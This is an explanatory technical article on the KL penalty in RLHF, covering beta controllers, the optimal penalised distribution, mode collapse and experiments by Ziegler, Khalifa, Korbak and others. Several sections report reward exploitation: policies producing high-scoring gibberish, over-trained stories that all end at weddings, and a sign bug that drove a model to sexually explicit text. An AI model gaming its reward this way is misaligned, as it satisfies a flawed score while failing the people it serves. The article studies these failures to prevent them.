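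This does not limit how far the policy can move over many rounds, because each round starts from the latest policy. Twenty-five increases of 20% would raise the probability of "twinkling" from 1% to about 95%. The KL penalty compares the policy with the original model in every round, so the penalty grows as the changes accumulate.

### Why the penalty was there

Ziegler and colleagues gave three reasons for the penalty. One is that it works as an entropy bonus. Entropy is the average of −log π, and it is high when a model spreads its probability over many texts. The average penalty can be split into two parts:

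−β × KL(π, π_ref) = β × entropy of π + β × E[ log π_ref(y | x) ]

The entropy part rewards variety, and the other part rewards text to which the reference model assigns high probability. In the earlier letter example, where the policy gave "smiled" a probability of 0.8 and "sighed" 0.2, the entropy is 0.500 nats and the average of log π_ref is −0.693. They add up to −0.193, the negative of the KL divergence calculated before.

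Without the entropy part, the best policy would always write the single continuation with the highest value of r + β log π_ref. *Sequence Tutor* aimed for this in its Q-learning version, and had to add randomness back when generating melodies. With both parts, the best policy spreads its probability over many continuations, and an exact formula gives that distribution.

The penalty also keeps the policy near text that the reward model can score reliably. Few of the original model's continuations would have been gibberish, so a reward model trained only on those had few examples from which to learn how to score it. Offline and online models performed about equally well on the style tasks, which suggests that the first reward model was still good enough as far from the original model as the penalty let the policy move.

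The third reason was that the penalty was part of the task. The labellers' instructions did not mention whether a continuation made sense or stayed on the subject. The researchers relied on the KL term to "encourage coherence and topicality". The reference model helps with both because it gives low probability to broken sentences and to sentences unrelated to the excerpt.

A perfect reward model for happiness would remove the concern about reliability, but it would not make the text coherent, because very happy text can be incoherent. In one experiment, the researchers defined the true reward as the output of a sentiment classifier, so the reward could not be wrong, but they still needed the KL penalty to keep the text coherent. If labellers had judged overall quality instead, the reward could have covered more of the task, leaving less to the penalty.

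### Adjusting β towards a KL target

Choosing a fixed β does not determine how far the policy will move. Training runs that differed only in their random seed sometimes ended with quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For the style tasks, the researchers therefore chose the KL divergence they wanted, 10 nats for sentiment and 6 for descriptiveness, and let a controller adjust β during training:

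e = clip( (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

Suppose the target is 10 nats, the measured divergence is 15, and β is 0.15. The relative error is 0.5, which the controller clips to 0.2, so β rises by 2% to 0.153. The table shows other cases with the same target.

| Measured KL | Relative error | After clipping | Change in β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −2% |
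| 9 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1% |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 11 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +1% |
| 15 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +2% |

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so the measured divergence is zero. β therefore begins to fall, which weakens the penalty until the divergence approaches its target. Because of the clipping, β needs at least 35 adjustments to double, or about 36,000 continuations at one adjustment per batch of 1,024.

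A slow controller avoids abrupt changes in the reward, but it cannot stop a sudden jump in the policy. When Hugging Face reproduced the sentiment task with a larger GPT-2 model and a target of 6 nats, the divergence in one run reached 17.5, apparently because the optimiser made overly large updates early in training. The controller also responds to the average divergence over many prompts, so the policy can drift much further on some prompts than on others.

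With a target, researchers choose the KL divergence and the controller adjusts β to reach it. This also makes training less sensitive to the scale of the reward, because the controller would raise β if all the scores doubled. For the summarisation tasks, the researchers kept β fixed at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts.

*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO, described an earlier controller. It doubled β when the divergence exceeded 1.5 times the target and halved β when the divergence fell below the target divided by 1.5. This controller measured divergence from the policy before the latest update, so it controlled the size of each step, as clipping does. It worked less well than clipping in the paper's experiments. The 2019 controller used a similar mechanism to limit the distance from the original model.

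The library PyTorch offers the 2019 controller as a ready-made component. *Pixelis* (2026), on visual reasoning, uses a more elaborate controller that responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. It reports that this controller settled faster than a purely proportional one. Adaptive control has become less common, though. Lambert says in *Lecture 10* of his course on training language models that practice has moved back to a small fixed β or, in many reasoning models, no KL penalty.

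### How people rated the results

The final evaluation used 1,024 excerpts held out from training. For each one, three labellers saw four continuations in random order, two from each of the models being compared, and picked the best. The majority decided which model won.

| Comparison | Trained model preferred |
|---|---|
| Sentiment: trained on 5,000 human choices vs. original model | 88% |
| Descriptiveness: trained on 5,000 human choices vs. original model | 86% |
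| Sentiment: trained on 5,000 human choices vs. trained on the review classifier | 77% |

With 1,024 excerpts, the sampling error on the first figure is about 2 percentage points. Variation between training runs, which the researchers could not estimate, may be larger. Majority voting also makes the preference look stronger than a single labeller's would. If the three labellers chose independently and each had a 78% chance of preferring the trained model, it could win a majority on 88% of excerpts.

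As OpenAI acknowledges, the judges were the same labellers whose choices had trained the models, so the figures mainly measure how well training matched that group's preferences. The 88% is a result for the whole method, including the reward model, PPO and the KL penalty. It provides little evidence about the penalty alone, because labellers did not compare the trained models with one trained without a penalty or with models trained to different KL targets. Since they were choosing for mood or description, they might also have missed a modest loss of coherence.

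### A test with a known reward

In the experiment where the review classifier replaced the human labellers, the researchers could measure how close the policy came to the best possible result, which they could not do with human labellers. The reward was the classifier's log odds that a text was positive, and the simulated labeller always picked the continuation with the highest reward.

The experiments used the smallest GPT-2 model, with 124 million parameters, a KL target of 8 nats and five random seeds. Some policies were trained directly on the classifier's output, and others on a reward model fitted to the simulated choices. The second group did nearly as well as the first once the reward model had 20,000 to 60,000 choices to learn from. Early in training, the learned reward sometimes led to faster progress than the classifier's output, as Christiano and colleagues had also found with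 Atari games and robots.

The researchers then varied how far the policy could move from the original model, measured by KL divergence. At each divergence, they compared the policy's reward with an estimate of the highest reward any policy could achieve at that distance. After training on two million continuations, the number used in the main experiments, the policy was still well below the estimated maximum, so part of its divergence came from changes that did little for sentiment. Longer training closed most of the gap. Two policies with the same KL divergence can therefore differ considerably in reward.

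The maximum was estimated by drawing many continuations from the original model and weighting those with high rewards more heavily. This becomes impractical at large divergences, because the high-reward continuations the estimate depends on are too rare in the original model's output. At 10 nats the method needs roughly e¹⁰, or 22,000, continuations per excerpt, and at 20 nats it needs nearly 500 million.

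PPO could go beyond the range where this comparison was possible. As the researchers allowed more divergence, the classifier's score kept rising, but the text became less natural. The score did not depend on whether the continuation still read like part of a book.

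## What happens when the penalty is missing or has the wrong sign?

Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty, on the review classifier's score alone. One of their test excerpts ends "He had given her so much and she". The original model continued "had no idea how to release that gift". The model trained without a penalty wrote "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The paper prints six samples from this model, two for each of three excerpts, and all six are this string.

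The average score was about +8.0. The score is the classifier's log odds that a text is positive, so +8.0 corresponds to odds of nearly 3,000 to 1, or a probability of 99.97%. By the reward alone, the training was almost completely successful.

### Why randomness does not bring back language

The classifier was trained on Amazon reviews and could only label text as positive or negative, not as nonsense. Words such as "easily" and "instantly" are probably more common in praise than in complaints. Few real reviews list such words without forming sentences, so the training data included little text like this, and reinforcement learning found some strings of these words that the classifier scored very highly.

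The researchers then replaced the penalty with an entropy bonus, using a target of 30 nats. This model wrote phrases like "Love this ride instantly tightly", mixed with the name Liam and the fragment "prisingly", apparently from "surprisingly". The bonus made the samples more varied, but they were still gibberish, and their average score was again about +8.0.

An entropy of 30 nats over 24 tokens is 1.25 nats per token, about as much randomness as choosing among three or four equally likely tokens at each step. This is equivalent to spreading the model's output evenly over about 10 trillion texts. But nearly all possible strings of 24 tokens are nonsense, so a model can vary its output this much without ever writing a coherent sentence.

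The KL penalty rewards both variety and text that is likely under the reference model, while an entropy bonus rewards only variety. Suppose two models both have an entropy of 30 nats over 24 tokens. One writes prose whose tokens typically have a probability of 1 in 10 under the reference model, and the other writes incoherent text whose tokens typically have a probability of 1 in 10,000. Both models get the same entropy bonus, but the KL penalty is much larger for the second.

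| | Prose | Word salad |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 30 | 30 |
| Average of log π_ref | −55 | −221 |
| KL(π, π_ref) | 25 | 191 |
| Penalty with β = 0.15 | 3.8 | 28.7 |

Both models receive the same entropy bonus, but the KL penalty puts the word salad about 25 points behind. That gap is roughly three times the +8.0 score that the classifier gave to gibberish.

The paper does not repeat this test with a reward model trained on human choices. Such a model has learned from far more text than the classifier has, so it might give this particular nonsense low scores but still give high scores to some other kind.

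### An accurate reward can also ruin the text

A model can learn to write bad text even when the reward is always accurate, unlike the classifier's scores for gibberish. In *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020) trained GPT-2 to use a particular word. The reward was 1 if the word appeared anywhere in the text and 0 otherwise. One of the words was "Paris", which appeared in about 1 in 2,000 of the original model's texts. With simple reinforcement learning and no penalty, the model learned to repeat the word over and over. When the word was "Vampire", one of the samples contained only that word.

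A single "Paris" already earns the full reward, but repeating it doesn't lower the reward, and a model that is more likely to choose the word at each token is less likely to produce a text without it. If a model chooses "Paris" with a probability of 10% at each of 24 tokens, about 8% of its texts will lack the word. At 30% per token, only about 1 text in 5,000 will. The simple training update also makes every token in a successful text more probable, including the unnecessary repetitions.

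Every one of these texts with "Paris" was scored correctly, because the reward depended only on whether the word was present. The damage therefore differs from exploitation, in which a model finds texts that score higher than they should. Another possible problem is collapse, in which a model puts nearly all its probability on a few texts, whether or not their scores are correct.

Khalifa and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on a classifier for "very positive" text. Their results show that exploitation and collapse can occur separately. The table gives examples from 10,000 samples per model.

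| Training | Example | Copies in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier only | "This beautiful beautiful quality production quality high quality" | 1 |
| Classifier × probability under GPT-2 | "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 10,000 |
| Classifier with a KL penalty | "Thank you for supporting the journalism that our community needs!" | 4,418 |
| Classifier with a KL penalty | "Be the first to know. No one covers what is happening in our" | 3,560 |

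The model trained on the classifier alone wrote many different strings of praise, few of which made sense. For the next model, the researchers multiplied the classifier's output by the text's probability under the original GPT-2. This reward favours natural English, but the model wrote the same fluent, friendly sentence 10,000 times. Many texts can score well on the classifier, but usually only one has the highest product of the two numbers. In general, maximising a reward without a penalty leads to the single highest-scoring text, unless several tie.

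More labels or a better classifier can reduce exploitation, but they don't prevent collapse. Even a perfect sentiment classifier would give some continuation the highest score, and the best policy would write that continuation every time. The reward model scores one text at a time, so it cannot lower the score of a text the model has already written thousands of times. Collapse may not matter for a question with one right answer, but it matters a great deal for stories.

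A KL penalty discourages collapse but doesn't always prevent it. The penalised model in the table was trained with the method of Ziegler and colleagues, and two sentences made up 80% of its output. One reads like a newspaper's appeal for subscribers, which is hardly "very positive", so the model was also exploiting the classifier, even though it wrote good English. Khalifa and colleagues found a similar lack of variety in 5 of their 17 tasks. However, they were comparing the method with their own, and a different penalty weight might have given better results.

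Penalised training had the opposite problem with "Wikileaks", which appeared in only 8 of every 100,000 texts from the original model. The eight printed samples from the penalised model are ordinary and varied, but none contains the word. The model trained without a penalty learned to use it, in phrases such as "from Wikileaks by Wikileaks". The two models were also trained with different algorithms, so the penalty may not be the only cause of this difference.

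### Every story becomes a wedding

Text can stay fluent even when training has gone much too far. Paul Christiano, who worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers on human preferences, has described a model at OpenAI that the team accidentally over-trained on a reward for positive sentiment. Its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the model ended the story with a section break and started an unrelated story about a wedding.

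Christiano's explanation is that the reward came from a weak predictor of sentiment, which was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events. A wedding would then score highest no matter how the story began. A reunion or a recovery from illness might make a reader just as happy but would score lower.

Another researcher published this second-hand report in 2022, based on Christiano's account, and Christiano added the explanation in a comment. The report includes no samples or measurements, and it doesn't give the KL divergence or the weight of any penalty. The team had tried only prompts from fiction.

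A penalised model could still plausibly behave this way, because wedding stories are ordinary English. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the original model's stories reached a wedding. A model that wrote only those stories, in their original proportions, would have a KL divergence from the original model of ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. That is below the 10-nat target that Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment. Each story would look normal on its own, so a reader would have to read several to notice that they all ended the same way.

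OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a milder case in much more detail. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" by 52%. The company later traced the pattern to a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

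One training reward was meant to encourage the personality's playful style. OpenAI compared answers to the same problems with and without the creature words, and found that this reward gave higher scores to the answers with them in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Mentions of creatures also rose by nearly the same proportion in training samples without the Nerdy instructions, even though the reward applied only to samples with those instructions. OpenAI thinks that reusing the model's own outputs as training examples reinforced the habit of mentioning creatures.

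OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then and had the same tendency to mention goblins, so the company added an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex. The account doesn't mention a KL penalty, so it isn't evidence about whether one would have helped. It shows that rewarding a style can make a model favor a particular image while its text remains fluent.

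### A bug that reversed the reward

Ziegler and colleagues had a much worse failure, also with fluent text, when a code change reversed the sign of the reward. They explain that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty. The model learned to write natural language with the lowest possible score.

The intended reward was r − β × log(π / π_ref). Reversing both terms once gives −r + β × log(π / π_ref), which rewards the model for moving away from the original and would lead to gibberish. The reported result requires −r − β × log(π / π_ref). The bug most likely reversed the whole reward, including the penalty, and then reversed the penalty again, which restored its proper sign.

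The table shows the effect on three invented continuations, with β set to 0.15.

| Continuation | r | Log-ratio | Intended reward | Both terms reversed | Only r reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and fluent | 2 | 5 | **1.25** | −1.25 | −2.75 |
| Sexually explicit and fluent | −3 | 8 | −4.20 | 4.20 | **1.80** |
| Gibberish | −3 | 200 | −33.00 | **33.00** | −27.00 |

The bold figure in each column marks the continuation that training would favour. If only the sign of r is reversed, the penalty still rules out gibberish, so training favours fluent text with a low score.

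The labellers had a rule against choosing sexually explicit continuations, so the reward model had learned to give such text very low scores. With the sign reversed, these became the highest rewards available. The language model quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the excerpt was innocent, a result the researchers called "maximally bad output".

The KL penalty could not prevent this, because it depends only on the probabilities under the two models and not on whether r rewards happiness or misery. It helps keep the text fluent, but the reward alone determines which sentiment the model is trained to produce.

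Because the text was fluent, an automatic fluency check would also have been less likely to catch the bug than if the model had produced gibberish. The researchers were asleep during the run and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. This would have let any labeller who saw the explicit text halt the training.

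## What distribution over texts does the penalised objective aim for, and does it keep text varied?

For any reward and any β above zero, one distribution over continuations maximises reward minus the KL penalty. This target distribution, π*, is the original model with each continuation's probability scaled up or down according to its reward.

A model may produce repetitive text because the target distribution itself concentrates on a few continuations, in which case even perfect training would produce repetition. It may also do so because training fails to reach a varied target.

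### Deriving the optimum

For a single prompt, which is omitted from the notation, the objective without a penalty is the average reward, Σ π(y) r(y). An average cannot exceed the largest value in it, so training without a penalty leads to the single highest-scoring continuation, or to any mix of continuations that tie for the highest score.

With the penalty, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

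Since r(y) equals β × log exp(r(y)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(π) = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / ( π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) ) )

This resembles a KL divergence between π and the products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β). Those products do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing each one by their sum, Z, turns them into a distribution:

Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

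Replacing each product in the objective with Z × π*(y) gives

J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*)

Z depends on the original model, the reward and β, but not on π, so training can change only the second term. That term is zero when π = π* and negative otherwise, so the objective has a single maximum, β log Z, at π*. As *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* points out, the equation also applies to networks that cannot represent π* exactly. Of the policies such a network can represent, the one with the smallest KL(π, π*) has the highest objective.

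There are now two KL divergences. The training code subtracts the distance from the original model, KL(π, π_ref), from the reward. The distance from the target, KL(π, π*), shrinks as training succeeds. Lambert also separates the penalty in the reward from the divergence that training minimises.

The formula for π* can't replace training in practice, because Z is a sum over every possible continuation, and there are far too many to add up. Reinforcement learning approaches π* without computing Z. A later method, Direct Preference Optimization, avoids Z by solving the formula for the reward.

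### An example with three continuations

Suppose a prompt has only three possible continuations, one neutral, one cheerful and one joyful. The original model assigns them probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and their rewards are 0, 2 and 4. The calculation below uses β = 1.

| Continuation | π_ref | r | exp(r/β) | Product | π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.900 | 0.43 |
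| Cheerful | 0.09 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 0.32 |
| Joyful | 0.01 | 4 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.26 |

The products add up to Z = 2.111, and dividing each one by Z gives the last column. The next table shows the target for other values of β.

| β | Neutral | Cheerful | Joyful | Average reward | KL(π*, π_ref) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
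| 1 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 1.66 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 3.62 | 3.67 | 0.52 |
| 0.25 | 0.00001 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 3.99 | 4.58 | 0.02 |
| No penalty | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.00 | 4.61 | 0 |

Halving β from 1 to 0.5 makes the KL divergence four times as large and changes the neutral continuation from the most common to the least common. As β decreases, the entropy rises and then falls. At β = 1 it is close to ln 3, or 1.10, the maximum for three continuations. The target distribution can therefore be more varied than the original model if that model usually wrote the same low-scoring text.

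We can also check the equation J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*) with these numbers. With β = 1, the highest possible value of J is ln 2.111, or about 0.75.

| Policy | Average reward | KL(π, π_ref) | Objective | KL(π, π*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Joyful every time | 4.00 | 4.61 | −0.61 | 1.35 |
| π* | 1.66 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0 |

In each row, the objective is 0.75 minus the last column, apart from rounding. Always writing the joyful continuation earns the most reward, but at this β it gives a lower objective than not training.

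### The original model as a prior

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the formula as an instance of Bayes' theorem. A prior distribution describes what is plausible before seeing some evidence. Multiplying it by the likelihood of the evidence and rescaling gives the posterior distribution. Here the original model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

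Suppose the reward r(y) is the log of the probability that a reader would call text y positive, and β is 1. Then π*(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) times that probability. By Bayes' theorem, this is the distribution of the original model's texts given that a reader called them positive. With β = 0.5 the probability is squared, as if two independent readers had both called the text positive. With β = 0.1 it is raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent readers had all done so.

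Other rewards fit this reading less well. Ziegler and colleagues, for example, used a classifier's log odds that a text was positive as the reward, rather than its log probability. With β = 1, log probabilities give almost the same weight to a text that the classifier rates 99.97% likely to be positive and one it rates 95% likely. Log odds give the first about 175 times the weight of the second, so when the classifier is already confident, small differences in its probabilities have a large effect on the target.

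A reward model trained on human choices raises a similar problem. On the original Bradley-Terry scale, a gap of 1 means that people choose the higher-scoring text 73% of the time. At β = 1, this gap multiplies the ratio of that text's probability to the other's by 2.7, which matches the odds of a person choosing it. At β = 0.1, the ratio is multiplied by 22,000, although more than a quarter of people would still choose the other text.

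Korbak and colleagues concluded that the penalty has a principled basis. Maximising reward alone treats a language model as a rule for choosing the best action, and produces a model that always writes the same text. Adding the penalty turns the task into variational inference, which means finding, among the distributions a network can represent, the one closest to a posterior.

They supported this by noting that reinforcement learning without a KL term leads to degenerate text, while methods that minimise a KL divergence without reinforcement learning, such as that of Khalifa and colleagues, work well. They inferred that the divergence accounts for the success of RLHF. The comparison supports the need for a suitable target, but such a target isn't enough to keep text varied. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, penalised training sometimes produced little variety.

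The Bayesian view separates choosing a target from approximating it. A developer could check the target, for example, by drawing texts from the original model and discarding the unacceptable ones. If the remaining texts are still not what the developer wants, the target is wrong, and better training won't help.

The paper acknowledges that the theory does not explain why average reward in some RLHF experiments grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little help with choosing settings. This matters particularly for β, because in the three-continuation example the posterior is nearly even at β = 1 and almost entirely joyful at β = 0.25, and Bayes' theorem does not determine which is better.

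### Should the best output be random?

Korbak and colleagues argued that a model should not write only one text, even if the reward were perfect and that text were the best. They accepted that there is a case for caring only about the best output in tasks such as translation and summarisation. But they noted that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

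Paul Christiano disagreed in a reply to an online version of the argument. He liked the separation between choosing a target and approximating it, but wrote that "the optimal action is not random" and that training should often aim for a policy with no randomness. He argued that if someone wants ten different answers, the reward should include that. It could score each attempt on how well it solves the problem given that the earlier attempts failed, so answers more similar to previous ones would score lower. Staying close to web text seemed to him "more of a hack". He instead favoured a KL term to keep the model exploring and to make it change slowly enough for the reward model to keep up.

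Another commenter replied that this relies on people eventually giving good feedback, even on requirements as hard as truthfulness. Anyone who doubts that they will has a reason to keep the model's output near existing text, to protect against the model exploiting bad feedback. A further reply argued that web text may already be close to what people want. If so, the reward model would only need to judge small adjustments to it, which is easier than judging arbitrary text.

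Christiano's objection is strong where variety is the only concern. In the three-continuation example, increasing β from 0.5 to 1 makes the output more varied mostly by raising the probability of the neutral continuation. Someone who wanted many different joyful stories would gain little from this. A reward that compares texts with each other could encourage such variety directly.

The replies are stronger on bad feedback. Ziegler and colleagues needed the original model to keep the text coherent because their reward didn't measure coherence, and a reward for variety would not have fixed that. But the original model protects only against errors to which it assigns low probability, so it offers much less protection when the reward model overrates ordinary English, as happened with text about weddings.

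### What the exact optimum implies for variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that KL penalties prevent collapse, with a proof that the optimum gives every output some probability if the original model does. This holds because the factor exp(r/β) is never zero. The proof is correct, but it still allows the optimum to put almost all its probability on one output. At β = 0.25, the joyful continuation makes up 997 of every 1,000 samples, and the neutral one has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

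GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, used a more informative measure, the ratio between the probabilities of two texts. Z cancels out, which leaves

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β )

If two texts are equally likely under the original model, the ratio of their probabilities in the target distribution grows exponentially with the reward gap divided by β. With a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, the better text becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. The target then puts almost all its probability on the highest-scoring text, despite the KL penalty.

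With the starting β of 0.15 from the 2019 style tasks, a reward gap of 0.1 makes the higher-scoring text only about twice as likely as the other, while a gap of one standard deviation makes it about 790 times as likely. Values of β from different projects are therefore comparable only if the rewards have the same scale.

When the better text is also the rarer one, β determines which of them the target favours. The two are equally likely when

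β = (r(y₂) − r(y₁)) / ( log π_ref(y₁) − log π_ref(y₂) )

In the three-continuation example, this gives values between 0.87 and 0.91 for the three pairs, so with β near 0.9 each continuation gets about a third of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the formula in a small simulation with two groups of good outputs, which had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0. The formula predicted a switch in preference at β = 0.132, and the preference switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

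If two texts have the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, and the ratio between their probabilities stays what it was in the original model, whatever the value of β. If a question has two correct answers and the original model gives one 15 times as often as the other, the target will too. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, because they call a distribution multimodal only if every high-reward text has a high probability. But the target is no less varied among correct answers than the original model. The title of their paper fits weak penalties with unequal rewards better than it fits equal rewards.

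*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* examines the case where every valid text earns a reward of 1 and every other text earns 0. Without a penalty, every distribution over valid texts is optimal, including one that always produces the same text. The penalty makes the optimum unique. As β approaches zero, this optimum approaches what the paper calls the filtered model, which is the original model with invalid texts removed and the rest kept in their original proportions.

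A very small penalty therefore has a different optimum from no penalty. The difference could be large, as in the "Paris" task of Khalifa and colleagues, where 1 in 2,000 of GPT-2's texts contains the word. The filtered model would write only those texts, with all their variety, at a KL divergence from GPT-2 of ln 2,000, or 7.6 nats. The model trained without a penalty just repeated the word.

### Would the forward KL keep more variety?

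A flexible model can match both peaks of a two-peaked distribution by minimising either the reverse or the forward KL. According to a common rule of thumb, minimising the reverse KL makes a model settle on one peak, while minimising the forward KL makes it cover all of them. GX-Chen and colleagues explain that this rule comes from fitting a simple shape, such as one bell curve, to a distribution with two peaks. The curve can't match both, so the choice of divergence determines which error results.

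The rule also doesn't carry over directly to a penalty on a reward. Replacing KL(π, π_ref) with KL(π_ref, π) changes the target to

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-continuation example with β = 1, Λ is about 4.014, and the probabilities are 0.22, 0.04 and 0.73. The average reward is about 3.0. The reverse KL gives the same average reward at β = 0.65, with probabilities of 0.12, 0.26 and 0.62. The forward KL keeps more of the neutral continuation but almost loses the cheerful one, and its target has the lower entropy of the two, 0.70 compared with 0.90.

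### What training produced in experiments

Training may never reach the policy that the formula describes. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured variety before and after RLHF in LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 Reddit posts and compared the summaries in wording, meaning and how often they contradicted one another. RLHF produced much less variety in wording and meaning than supervised training on human-written summaries, but made no clear difference to contradictions.

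RLHF also slightly reduced the variety between summaries of different posts. The reward model alone does not explain this, because using it to pick the best of 16 summaries from the supervised model kept the variety between posts similar or increased it. The researchers found no meaningful differences in variety for models trained to follow instructions, possibly because their measures were designed for short texts.

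Kirk and colleagues also tested whether a stronger penalty would restore the lost variety. They trained models with β set to 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1.0. As β rose, the summaries became less varied, and their quality generally fell too. Under the formula, a sufficiently large β should instead increase variety, because the target then approaches the supervised model, which was the most varied. The paper does not explain the result, but the cause is probably the training process, unless even β = 1.0 was too small for this reward scale. The experiment used one small model from 2023, so it does not establish how penalties behave in general, but it shows that raising β does not reliably increase variety.

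In a simpler test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, to output a random number, either 1 or 2. Both answers earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They used penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.03 and several random seeds. In all but one run with the ordinary penalty, the model ended up giving only one of the two answers. In most of these runs that answer was 1, which the original model also favoured.

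Under the paper's own rule for equal rewards, the exact optimum keeps the original model's ratio between the two answers, so if the original model gave both regularly, the optimum would too. Any run that settled on 2 shifted towards the answer that was rarer in the original model, which the optimum never does. The experiment therefore shows that training can collapse onto one answer even when the objective's optimum includes both.

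### How training can overshoot the target

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, describe a mechanism that could explain this. They consider a model that chooses among a few outcomes and changes by following the exact gradient of its average reward. For two outcomes i and j, the change over time is

d/dt log( pᵢ / pⱼ ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ

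where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Common outcomes appear in more samples, so they get larger updates. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one pulls further ahead.

Suppose 20% of a model's stories end in a reunion, 10% end in a recovery from illness and 70% end sadly. Happy endings earn a reward of 1 and sad ones earn 0. The equation then gives the following path.

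| Stage of training | Reunion | Recovery | Sad | Reunions per recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2 |
| Middle | 75% | 15% | 10% | 5 |
| Later | 90% | 8% | 2% | 11 |

The two happy endings always receive the same reward, but the model drifts towards one of them. Neither sampling noise nor a lack of exploration causes this drift.

This collapse slows as sad endings disappear, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of a happy ending approaches zero. If every outcome had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero, and exact training would not change the probabilities. The paper describes the collapse as inevitable and exponentially fast, even when rewards are equal, but its claims about speed and equal rewards are too strong.

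A KL penalty changes where this process ends, because the optimum then has two reunions for every recovery. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty works against the drift, but say that it needs careful tuning. For example, when reunions are 11 times as common as recoveries and β is 0.001, the penalty gives a recovery an advantage of only 0.0017 points over a reunion, which random variation between batches can easily hide. If recoveries stop appearing in the samples, the algorithm cannot learn that they have this advantage. This may explain the missing answer in the experiment with 1 and 2, although neither paper tested that explanation.

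### When the network cannot reach the target

Another obstacle, according to *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, is that a real network usually cannot represent the filtered model exactly, so training can only produce an imperfect policy. With a small β, the objective ranks such policies mostly by how often their texts are valid and gives little weight to how varied those texts are.

The paper illustrates this with five texts, three of them valid. The original model gives the valid ones probabilities of 0.10, 0.22 and 0.18. The last two columns below apply the penalised objective to four policies from the paper.

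| Policy | Valid texts | Share valid | KL(π, π_ref) | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered model | 0.20, 0.44, 0.36 | 100% | 0.69 | 0.931 | 0.993 |
| Close to filtered | 0.19, 0.41, 0.33 | 93% | 0.44 | 0.886 | 0.926 |
| Mostly one text | 0.05, 0.05, 0.88 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.858 | 0.968 |
| Only one text | 1, 0, 0 | 100% | 2.30 | 0.770 | 0.977 |

The filtered model has the highest objective in both columns. If the network can't represent it and is limited to the other three policies, the best at β = 0.1 is the varied policy that makes occasional mistakes, while the best at β = 0.01 is the policy that repeats a single text. Lowering β can therefore move the best policy the network can represent further from the filtered model, even though it brings the exact optimum closer.

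This assumes that a network can more easily learn to produce only valid texts if it produces a narrow range of them. That seems plausible, since memorising one valid answer is simpler than learning a rule that separates all valid texts from invalid ones. The paper supports the assumption with an argument and a small experiment, but these do not show how strong the effect is in large models.

Results from models trained on verifiable rewards, which are given by checking the answer, fit this account. As the same paper summarises, these models are often more accurate on the first attempt but solve fewer problems when given many attempts, sometimes fewer than the original model. Researchers often call this sharpening, because training concentrates the model's output on answers that were already likely.

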